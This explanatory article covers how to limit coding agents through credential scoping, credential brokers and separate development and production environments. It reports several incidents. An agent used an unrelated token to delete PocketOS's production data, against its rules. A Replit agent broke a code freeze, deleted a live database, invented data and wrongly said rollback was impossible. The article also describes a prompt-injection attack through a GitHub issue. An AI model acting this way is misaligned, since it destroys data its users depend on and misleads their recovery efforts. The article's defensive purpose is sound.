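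On Fedora Linux, the microVM software that Fedora Magazine recommends assigns so little memory by default that programs may crash. It also ignores the user account named in the `Dockerfile` and starts as the administrator, so Claude Code would refuse to skip permission prompts until the developer switched accounts.

These inconveniences may not be the main reason people work without isolation. Of the 68 coding-agent users in the survey, 26 currently used an isolated environment and 35 never had. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it, while only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. The sample was small, and because a third of it worked in cybersecurity, use among ordinary developers is probably lower.

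Another drawback of isolation is that it keeps out companies' security software. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which watches each computer for suspicious programs and file changes. With Cowork, this software detects only a single virtual machine process and can't inspect what runs inside. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but says this doesn't replace live monitoring. A company could therefore learn from the logs that an agent had emptied a shared folder, but its security software couldn't have detected the command as it ran inside the virtual machine.

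## Limiting what a credential allows

A container or virtual machine can hide a developer's files from an agent, but it does not protect a database or cloud account that the agent can reach over the network. The remote service checks the credential sent with each request, so an agent whose credential permits deletion can delete data even from inside a locked-down microVM.

PocketOS lost its production database in April 2026 when a coding agent used a token that the company's founder had created to manage web addresses. The token was valid, and it permitted nearly everything else as well.

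### The four parts of a scope

A credential's scope consists of the actions it permits, the resources it permits them on, the environment those resources belong to, and how long it works. A credential for the web shop's voucher fix might allow reading and changing records (action) in the orders database (resource) in staging (environment) until five o'clock (duration). Getting one part wrong can make the other limits nearly useless. If the environment were production instead of staging, the same credential would let a faulty test overwrite real orders.

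Services usually group actions into levels. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives two examples. GitHub's repository roles run from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin. AWS, Amazon's cloud, classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. Permissions management needs the most care, because anyone who can change permissions can usually grant themselves the rest.

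Three other good practices are easy to confuse with scoping:

- Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one. This cuts off anyone who stole the old key, but the new one normally has the same permissions.
- Storing a key safely limits who can get hold of it. A key in a locked vault can still delete everything once someone takes it out.
- Identifying the user tells the service who is asking. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, treats this as a separate problem from broad scope. Giving the agent its own account makes the logs more useful, but the account may still have too many permissions.

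Credential scoping applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give each person or program only the permissions their work requires. The principle dates from the 1970s, but few organisations have ever followed it closely.

### Why a file sandbox allows the request

Suppose the web shop's agent uses `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to ask the hosting company to delete a disk. As with the database reset, a file sandbox that lets the agent read the token doesn't stop this, because the deletion happens on the hosting company's computers, which the laptop's kernel doesn't control.

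Egress control can block requests to the hosting company, unless the agent needs to make some for its work, such as restarting the staging site. Staging and production requests often go to the same address, so an allowlist of addresses can't permit one and block the other. The hosting company can distinguish them, so it is the natural place to limit what the credential allows.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

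PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database on Railway, a cloud platform. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened in a post the next day:

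1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk on which a database keeps its data.
2. It needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the platform. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of his company's services.
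3. It used `curl` to send a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID.
4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

Deleting the volume took nine seconds and erased both the production database and Railway's backups of the volume. Crane said the backups were lost because Railway stored them in the same volume, and he quoted a warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could still find was three months old.

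On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This "confession", which news coverage emphasized, is weak evidence about the cause because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question, and it may not match what produced the action. The deletion request is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway describe it identically. Crane also says that Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules both prohibited destructive actions of this kind.

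### What Railway restored and changed

Many accounts, including *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026), report that PocketOS permanently lost three months of data. Techzine reports that the company couldn't fully recover its recent data. Both versions match Crane's first post, which he wrote while Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

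Later statements from both companies contradict them. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post in which Crane says Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told him the data was recovered. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane and Cooper both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has "all their data" back. PocketOS therefore seems to have recovered everything, but only about two days after the deletion.

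Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also affected the backups' records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, but he doesn't specify whether Railway restored PocketOS's data from those or from the regular backups. Crane could not have restored the data from either himself.

Other customers could not count on the same help. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, someone else lost a volume through the API and asked on Railway's support forum for any copy the company had. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

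Railway then changed the API so that volumes deleted through it remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. Railway also delays the deletion of their backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) confirms the 48-hour period but lists no change to what tokens permit, and Abdelwahab promises only to make the existing token levels easier to understand. An agent that finds a similar token today could presumably still order a volume's deletion, but the owner would have two days to cancel it.

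### The union of every readable credential

Crane had not given the agent the domain token for its task, but the agent could use the token because it was in a file the agent could read. Most credentials that developers keep on disk are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them.

An agent's real authority is therefore the union of what all the credentials within its reach permit:

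**authority = scope of credential 1 ∪ scope of credential 2 ∪ … ∪ scope of credential *n***

Here *n* counts every credential that any of the agent's processes can read, including those in forgotten files. Parkinson and colleagues call everything an agent can cause to happen its "effective authority", which includes access through connected tool servers. Ambient authority is authority that a program has because of where it runs, without anyone granting it for the job.

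Suppose the web shop's developer gives the agent the staging database password and nothing else. The laptop also holds credentials from earlier work:

| Credential | Why it is on the laptop | Actions it permits | Resources it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging database password | The voucher fix | Read and change records | Staging database |
| GitHub token | Uploading code | Read and write | Every repository the developer can access |
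| Hosting token in an old script | Changing the shop's web address | Everything, including deletion | Staging and production |
| Cloud login | Uploading product photographs | Read, replace and delete files | All stored files, including database backups |
| **All four together** | | **Everything above** | **Everything above** |

The task needs only the access in the first row, but the agent has the access in the last. Making the staging password read-only would leave the production database just as exposed, because the agent could still delete it with the hosting token. To reduce the agent's authority over a resource, the developer has to restrict or remove the broadest credential that covers it.

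The list may also be incomplete. If the cloud login can open a store of saved passwords, every password in that store belongs in the table too.

Combining permissions creates further risks. Ganesan and Parkinson et al. both describe a 2025 attack in which someone planted instructions in a public GitHub issue. An agent read the issue and followed the instructions, opening its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. Reading public issues, reading private code and publishing text are all ordinary permissions, and one broad token granted all three.

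An agent can't use a credential directly if its processes can't read it or can't contact the service that accepts it. File access rules and egress controls can therefore reduce an agent's authority without changing its credentials. A credential broker can make requests for the agent without revealing the key.

### How many keys are broad or long-lived

In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, stole credentials that developers had left accessible on their machines. According to Ganesan, the malware collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, or about two per machine. It used the coding agents installed there to search for them.

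Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, which often stay valid until someone replaces them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant an application limited access without sharing a password or permanent key. These percentages count every published server equally, so a few widely used servers could make the percentages among actual users quite different.

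Long-lived keys also get exposed publicly. Another survey cited by Ganesan found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 still worked.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a software vendor's finding that identities in its customers' cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that test and publish code, had more permissions than they needed. Vendors that study cloud permissions often sell tools to manage them, and some unused permissions may be there for emergencies. Even if the true figures were much lower, excess access would still be normal.

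### Making a narrower credential

On GitHub, the older type of personal access token works across every repository its owner can access. Parkinson and colleagues calculate that an agent using GitHub's MCP server with such a token and its `repo` scope gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens let the owner select individual repositories and set read or write access for each kind of content. A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the 2025 attack.

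Even a fine-grained token can allow more than it appears to. For example, permission to upload code generally includes permission to delete branches, unless separate repository rules protect them.

Cloud accounts often use roles, which are named sets of permissions that a person or program can take on for a while. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, give `ec2:*` as an example of the permissions companies commonly assign to agents. The asterisk allows every action in Amazon's service for renting servers, including deleting them. A developer can reduce a role for one session by adding a session policy when requesting temporary credentials:

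```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/shop-developer \
  --role-session-name voucher-fix \
  --duration-seconds 900 \
  --policy '{
    "Version": "2012-10-17",
    "Statement": [{
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-staging-photos/*"
    }]
  }'
```

The `shop-developer` role may be able to delete every file the company stores, but the session policy permits only downloading files from the staging photo store. AWS allows only actions that both the role and the session policy permit, so the temporary credentials can only download those photos. They expire after 900 seconds, the shortest session AWS offers.

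The developer should run this command outside the agent's sandbox and pass in only the temporary credentials. If the agent can still read the login in `~/.aws/credentials`, it can request another session with the full role, because the session policy limits only the first session.

Expiry mainly protects against stolen and forgotten keys, because a key left in an old script is harmless once it has expired. It does much less to prevent an accident during the session. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, while even the shortest AWS session lasts 15 minutes.

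Railway recommends that agents connect through its own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and asks the user to select the projects the agent may manage. Abdelwahab claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but an agent connected through it could still find an account-wide token in an old file and call the API directly.

### Which limits would have saved the PocketOS database

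Crane argued that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited access. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed. An account token covers everything the user can access, a workspace token covers one team's workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to a single environment. A fourth option, OAuth, is for outside applications and offers more detailed permissions. PocketOS had an account token, and Abdelwahab admitted that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

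Railway is right that Crane could have used a narrower token, but that might not have helped. The three token types differ in which resources and environments they cover, and Abdelwahab describes no way to limit them to particular actions. Crane needed the token to manage domains, presumably for the live service. A token limited to the production environment would have allowed that, but it could probably also have deleted the production volume.

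| Limit on the domain token | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Managing domains only | Yes |
| Staging environment only | Yes, but it couldn't have managed production domains |
| Production environment only | Probably not |
| One project only | Only if the database was in a different project |
| Expiry after one hour | Only if the hour had passed before the agent found the token |
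| A new token every month, with the same permissions | No |

Of these limits, only restricting the token's actions would reliably have prevented the deletion while still allowing the token's intended use. An expiry time would only have shortened the period in which the token could be misused. But Crane used the token only occasionally, to change a domain, so a one-hour expiry would probably have saved the database.

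Crane's demands include tokens that owners can limit by operation, environment and resource. The PocketOS case most strongly supports limiting them by operation.

### An experiment in predicting permissions

Choosing a scope by hand for every task would be tedious. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software could use the wording of a request to choose the agent's permissions before the agent starts.

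The test used 600 synthetic requests from six departments of an invented company. Each request came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of 15 possible ones such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan weighted the permissions 3, 2 or 1 according to risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points.

The system had two main parts. The first was a fixed limit for each department, similar to the role-based permissions that companies give their employees. The second was a classifier, a small language model that read the request and predicted which permissions it needed. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100:

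| Method | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The difference between the first two rows is the main argument for scoping by task. An engineer's job may involve databases, email and cloud servers over a year, but a single request usually involves only one or two of them.

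The 84.4% figure counts every permission the system removed, including those the task needed, so it doesn't measure success. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The last column shows the effect of removing needed permissions.

Most of the classifier's remaining errors were withholding permissions the task needed. It left about 4.9 of the 31 points in place, and only about 0.5 of those came from granting permissions the task didn't need. A better classifier would therefore do more to keep tasks from failing than to reduce exposure further.

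Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, should be at least 0.90. No version met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that Noyan tested for comparison, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission but gave 42% of tasks at least one unnecessary permission.

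A third part of the system blocked risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. It made no difference while the classifier was working. With the classifier switched off, it reduced possible exposure in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the pair. Noyan suggests checking for the pair when the agent tries to use the second permission, but hasn't tested this.

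No agent carried out any of the tasks, so the experiment measures how well software can predict a list of permissions but provides little evidence of how much damage this would prevent. Permissions may also be harder to predict for coding tasks than for these short office requests. For example, the voucher fix looked like a change to one calculation until the missing database column turned up.

### When a narrow scope breaks the work

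The strongest practical objection to narrow scopes is that nobody knows at the start what access a task will need. Parkinson and colleagues describe an ordinary afternoon in which a developer's agent needs read access to one repository to summarise issues, then write access to fix a failed build, and the next job may involve a different repository. If the agent stops for a new permission each time, the developer is likely to grant something broad and leave it in place. Developers would often have reason to do this with a system like Noyan's, which left 23% of tasks without all the access they needed.

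Leaving the agent with broad access and trusting it to use only what it needs doesn't look promising either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models across 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

Their own proposal is to let permissions expand temporarily. The agent starts with a small set and can borrow more, within limits set by its owner, by spending from a budget that refills over time. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent has already acquired, the price is multiplied by

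**1 / (1 − φ)**

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two. The system never grants the third. An element still counts after its permission expires, because whatever the agent read may still be in its prompt. The agent can see the prices and could choose a cheaper route, but nobody has yet tested the proposal, so it is unknown whether models would do so reliably.

The objection is convincing against trying to predict every permission in advance, but much weaker against withholding a few destructive ones. Few coding tasks require deleting a production volume, erasing backups or changing who has access to an account, and a person can do these things by hand when necessary. The web shop's developer could give the agent fairly broad access to staging and still withhold all of these permissions.

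This works only if the service offers tokens without those permissions. If a hosting company's tokens can't be limited by action, the safest choice is to store any token that covers production somewhere the agent can't read it.

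## Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment

An agent can sometimes use a credential that it can't read. For example, Docker Sandboxes lets an agent log in to other computers over SSH while the private key stays on the developer's laptop. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with the key, which is enough to log in, but can't read or copy the key.

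An agent that holds a key can copy it into a file, a log or a web request. Anyone who gets the copy can use it from any computer until someone revokes the key. A credential broker avoids this by holding the key outside the sandbox and adding it to the agent's requests.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key leaks in five stages. Suppose the web shop's developer pastes the hosting token into the agent's prompt. The harness copies it into the conversation history and logs, and the model may repeat it in code. Later, a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake leads the agent to misuse it. The hosting company accepts any request the token permits, and the token still works after the session ends. With a broker, the developer has no reason to paste the token, so those copies never exist.

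OpenAI warns that if the harness fetches a key from a secrets manager and puts it in the sandbox's environment, code that the agent writes can still read it.

### One request through a broker

OpenAI documents a broker for agents that run in its hosted sandboxes. If the web shop's agent needs to use GitHub, a request works like this:

1. Before the session, the developer stores the GitHub token in a vault, a store for credentials outside the sandbox. They list `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it.
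2. The sandbox starts with a variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which contains a placeholder. If the agent prints the variable, it gets this meaningless string.
3. The agent runs `curl https://api.github.com/user -H "Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN"`. The shell inserts the placeholder into the request's header, where GitHub expects a token.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts the request and checks the destination against the token's list of hosts.
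5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. GitHub accepts the token and returns the account's details, which the proxy passes back to the agent.

Some brokers don't need a placeholder. When the agent calls an MCP server's tool, such as `search_issues`, the broker looks up the credential for that server's address.

The list in step 4 is separate from the sandbox's network allowlist. The web shop's agent may need to contact the npm registry, but those requests don't require a GitHub token. If the agent sends the placeholder there, the registry receives only the meaningless string. A broker has to check on every request that the credential is allowed for that destination. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that, until a fix in November 2026, Docker Sandboxes could send a developer's key to a destination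 the developer had never approved.

An approved service can also send a key back, as some do by repeating the request's headers in error messages. For keys that developers add themselves, Docker's proxy searches the response for the key and masks it, but Docker says the proxy can't recognise every form the key might take.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends that the proxy replace placeholders only in a request's headers, because the body often contains material the agent is working on. If the proxy also replaced them in the body, an agent could write the placeholder into a page on Notion, an online workspace, and the real key would appear on the page.

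### Claude Cowork, Managed Agents and Docker Sandboxes

Claude Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the keychain, the host computer's password store. Its virtual machine holds only a session token with narrower permissions. Anthropic designed the token so that revoking it doesn't affect the user's own login. Code in the virtual machine could still leak the token, but it would be much less useful to an attacker than the user's credentials.

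Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents on hosted infrastructure. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common older design in which the harness, the agent's code and the credentials share one container. Managed Agents instead runs the harness and the credential vault outside the sandbox. For command-line programs, a proxy replaces placeholders much as in OpenAI's design. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists the command-line programs for Notion and Sentry, an error-tracking service, among those that work.

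Docker Sandboxes runs the proxy on the developer's computer and normally reads the keys from that computer's keychain. On Linux machines without a keychain, it stores them in an ordinary file, which any program running under the developer's account can presumably read.

| | Claude Cowork | Claude Managed Agents | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the real credential? | The user's keychain | A vault outside the sandbox | Usually the developer's keychain |
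| What does the sandbox hold? | A limited session token | A placeholder, or nothing for MCP servers | A placeholder |
| What does the design cover? | Anthropic's own API | MCP servers, and programs that send a key unchanged in a web request | Eleven built-in services, including GitHub and OpenAI, and others the developer adds |
| What can still leak from inside? | The session token | Tokens that a program obtains by logging in | Login tokens, if an add-on's settings pass them through |

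A built-in credential setting can cover less of a service than its name suggests. Docker's GitHub setting covers GitHub's main sites but not `npm.pkg.github.com`, where companies keep private JavaScript packages. A developer who needs those packages has to add a separate entry.

Hosting part of the system yourself can also remove the protection. For example, Anthropic's customers who run their own sandboxes need their own proxy to replace placeholders with real credentials. In November 2026, Anthropic began a private beta in which customers can also host the harness and vault. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* notes that the beta's proxy adds credentials only for MCP tools and "supported API calls", and advises checking any other service before an agent uses it.

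Brokers also create new targets. A vault holds many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that there had been unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored with it. Docker Sandboxes can fetch a key by running a helper program on the host. If that program were in the project folder, the agent could change it, and the altered version would run outside the sandbox. Docker therefore tells developers to keep such programs out of any folder the sandbox can write to.

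### Services that still need a key inside

Replacing a placeholder works only if the program sends the key unchanged. Amazon's cloud tools use the secret key to compute a signature for each request and send the signature instead of the key. With a placeholder, they compute the wrong signature, and Amazon rejects the request. The proxy can't fix this by swapping one string for another.

Some programs exchange a long-lived secret for a temporary session token. The proxy protects the secret in the outgoing request, but in Managed Agents the session token arrives in the sandbox unmasked. Anthropic advises developers to do the exchange themselves and store the session token in the vault.

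Databases are also difficult because these proxies handle web requests, while the usual PostgreSQL or MySQL client logs in through the database's own protocol. KERNEL, a company that runs web browsers for agents, uses Anthropic's vault to connect its agent to databases of customer activity, presumably through a web interface.

When an operation needs the real secret, OpenAI recommends keeping the secret in the developer's application and giving the agent a tool that requests the operation. The web shop's developer could write a small program that holds the Amazon login and uploads one product photograph when the agent asks. This takes more work than a placeholder, but it also limits the agent to the operations the developer has programmed. If that's too much work, temporary credentials with a narrow session policy are probably the best alternative.

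### A test of one vault in September 2026

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a credential broker, on 27 September 2026. All five researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. Code in the product's sandbox receives only the names of connectors, each of which links a stored credential to one service.

One experiment used a connector for GitHub, and the other used one for FRED, an economic data service. Test code searched for the credentials in the sandbox's environment variables, in 12 common file locations, and in its own outgoing requests. It also contacted cloud metadata addresses, unrelated services, and three "echo" sites that send back whatever they receive.

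All 16 checks passed. GitHub accepted a request from code that contained no token. The echo sites received no key, and OpenAI's API rejected a request because it had no credential, even though the GitHub connector was active, so the vault wasn't adding the token to every request.

The FRED connector failed to log in because the vault was set to put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the URL. This failure was scored separately from the 16 security checks, but it makes the other FRED results less informative because, without a successful request, there is no confirmation that the vault was adding the key at all.

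The study has no test without the vault for comparison. Instead, the researchers rated eight threats with and without it, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of 1 to 5:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| A key goes to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a key in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
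| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages reveal a key | 16 | 8 |
| Someone sets up a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the researchers' judgements about their own company's product, so the sizes of the reductions mean little. The pattern is more believable, with the largest reductions for threats that involve copying or moving a key and the smallest in proportion for excessive permissions, which a vault doesn't change.

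In the experiments, the basic mechanism worked with GitHub under normal conditions. The experiments didn't cover redirects from an approved site to another site, an attacker in control of an approved service, or attempts to trick an agent. The researchers say the most valuable next step would be to run a standard set of prompt injection attacks against a system with a vault.

### Ordering a deletion without the password

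Suppose the web shop's developer moves the production database password from `.env` to a small program outside the sandbox. The program logs in to the database, runs the agent's commands and returns the results. The agent can no longer read the password, but while fixing the voucher test, it sends `DROP TABLE orders`. The program runs the command, and the database deletes every order.

The developer could prevent this by giving the broker the password for a read-only account, which narrows the credential's scope. They could instead limit the requests the broker accepts, for example to looking up one order by its number.

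| The agent tries to | Full-access password, any command | Read-only password, any command | Full-access password, order lookup only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the password | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Send the password to another computer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Delete the orders | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Copy every customer's address | Succeeds | Succeeds | Possible, one order at a time |

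The broker protects the password in all three cases, but only the read-only account and the request rule protect the orders. Neither fully protects the customers' addresses, because the agent has permission to read them. Egress control can stop the agent from sending the addresses elsewhere, and the broker could limit how many orders the agent looks up per hour.

A request rule works best when it lists a few permitted operations. OpenAI's example agent for GitHub can call only `search_issues` and `issue_read`, even if its token also allows changes. A rule meant to block dangerous database commands can miss some, as a filter on shell commands can. In PostgreSQL, a command that begins with `SELECT`, which normally reads data, can call a function that deletes it. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking requests with fixed rules outside the model and requiring a person's approval for deletions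 and changes to production.

A broker could have helped at PocketOS if Crane had kept the domain token in a vault and connected it only to sessions that managed domains. The agent working in staging then couldn't have used the token. But an agent in a domain session could still have sent the deletion request, and the broker would have added the token. Stopping that would have required a rule that allowed domain changes but refused `volumeDelete`.

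### A practitioner who trusts agents with production secrets

Jake Gold, an infrastructure engineer who builds tools for coding agents, thinks hiding keys from agents is overrated as protection. In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now* (Gold, 2026), he describes giving agents access to his SSH keys, email password and production machines. He keeps the secrets in a vault his company makes, and commands usually fetch them by name without showing them to the model. This is looser than a broker because the agents can read the values if they need to.

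Gold's main argument for production access is productivity, because an agent that has it can investigate an outage, read the logs, deploy a fix and check that it worked. He compares granting it to giving an inexperienced colleague the access their job requires, despite the risk that they fall for a scam. He also thinks the newest models are hard to trick, although he limits this claim to work on a codebase he trusts. He still runs his agents in containers because they sometimes delete the wrong directory.

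In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the instructions to send out the cloud credentials came from the employee using the agent, so working only on trusted code wouldn't have helped. Newer models may be harder to trick, but it's unclear how much that would help when the instructions come from the user.

Gold is right that hiding a key doesn't prevent destruction. An agent with administrator access to a production server can erase it without seeing the SSH key. He accepts that a proxy makes access easier to limit, revoke and audit, but thinks this matters less than what the agent can do once it has logged in.

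That argument is much stronger for narrower permissions than for letting agents read the keys. If one of Gold's agents leaked his email password, the thief could use it until Gold noticed and changed it. A stricter broker would remove that risk for many of his secrets while leaving the agents with the same access to production, so most of his productivity argument doesn't apply to it. It would take some setup, and a few services wouldn't work with placeholders. To limit the damage on the server itself, he could replace the administrator login with an account that can read logs and deploy releases but can't delete data. That account would probably still be enough for most of the outage work he describes.

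## Separating development from production

An agent that can't get hold of a production credential can't delete production data, even when it runs the wrong command. Most programming doesn't need that credential, because developers can build and test a change on invented data. Teams therefore try to keep development and production apart.

### Three conditions for separation

Development is separate from production if three things are true:

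- **Different data.** A change to the development database leaves the production database as it was.
- **Different credentials.** Production refuses every credential that the agent can reach while it works in development.
- **One controlled route.** Changes reach production only through a release, a fixed procedure that a person or an automatic check can stop.

Many setups that look separate fail the second condition. Suppose the web shop's agent decides to reset the development database:

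| The shop's setup | Result of the reset |
|---|---|
| One database for both testing and live orders | Every order is gone |
| Two databases that accept the same password | One wrong address in the command deletes the orders |
| Two databases, with the production password in `.env` and a note telling the agent not to use it | The orders survive if the agent follows the note |
| Two databases, with only the development password within reach | The agent deletes test data, and production would refuse its login |

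PocketOS's situation was much like the one in the second row, because its agent was working in staging but found a token that also worked on production.

Labeling a database "development" doesn't separate it from production. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a user noticed that the words "Development Database" had appeared above their app's only database, which held real users' data. Conversely, the variable `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` in Replit's shell may be set to `production` even when the shell is connected to the development database, because the variable describes Replit's own platform.

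Even accurate notes may not stop an agent from confusing databases. In another thread, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, the agent mixed up a project's databases even though the instruction file explained which was which. It put new data in the development database, so the data wouldn't have appeared in the published app. That was a nuisance, but with one credential for both databases, the same confusion could have changed live data.

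### Jason Lemkin's project on Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, was "vibe coding" an app on Replit, which means he described the software in plain language and an AI wrote the code. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day he was already complaining that the agent made unrequested changes and invented data.

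Lemkin declared a code freeze. His instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run database commands without permission and had "panicked" after some queries returned nothing. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this account is weak evidence about the cause.

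Lemkin's freeze was only text in the prompt, and nothing on Replit enforced it. According to SaaStr, the preview, development and live versions of the app all shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. His agent could therefore reach the live data through the app's normal connection, without a stray token like the one the PocketOS agent used.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But in a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, which may just mean that he ran the rollback himself. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the deletion had no rollback, which contradicts Lemkin's account.

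The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject, according to SaaStr, so its answer was probably a guess. A user who believed it could have given up on recoverable data. After a loss like this, the provider's documentation and support staff are much better sources than the agent.

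Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact, that an agent working in development had deleted data from a production database, and called it unacceptable. The Stack is sceptical about the story in general, since Lemkin didn't publish his full prompts and "production" is a strong word for an app he had built in days. Both points are fair and make it hard to judge what led up to the deletion or how much harm it would have done to a business.

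Masad announced several changes within days:

- Replit would automatically give apps separate development and production databases.
- It was working on staging environments.
- A planning mode would let users discuss a project with the agent without risking the code.
- Replit would refund Lemkin and investigate the incident, as NDTV reports.

SaaStr also lists better rollback and giving the agent access to Replit's documentation. Of these measures, the separate databases would most clearly have saved the records. Planning mode helps while it's on, but SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze.

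### One variable name, two databases

Suppose the web shop's developer moves the shop to Replit. The code connects to its database with a line like this:

```js
const pool = new Pool({ connectionString: process.env.DATABASE_URL });
```

`DATABASE_URL` is an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Its value contains the database's address, user name and password. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database in the project editor, the shell and the agent's sessions, and to the production database in the published app.

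The same code therefore works in both places without edits, and the agent never needs the production address to write it. If the agent resets the database that `DATABASE_URL` points to, it deletes the test orders. When the agent needs to read live data, Replit gives it a read-only copy.

This protects only the databases Replit manages. If the developer adds an outside database's address to Secrets, Replit's store for keys, the agent may be able to use that address with all the rights it grants.

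Some older apps may also still use one database for both development and production. Developers can check whether the part beginning with `ep-` is the same in both database addresses. If it is, the app may not have separate databases. Copying an app on the old system also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so the original and the copy shared live data. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin lost his records.

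### How a schema change reaches production

A database's schema defines its tables, their columns and what each column may contain. New code often needs a new schema, so a release has to change the production database as well as the program. A migration is a set of commands that makes this change.

Suppose the agent decides that the `voucher` column in the shop's `orders` table should be called `voucher_code`. On Replit, the change goes through these steps:

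1. The agent renames the column in the development database and updates the code. Production stays the same.
2. The developer starts to publish the app. Replit compares the schemas of the two databases and generates a migration from the differences, as Thom, in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, describes.
3. Replit tries the migration on a temporary copy of the production database and flags changes that could remove data. The developer can also open a preview of the app that uses the copy.
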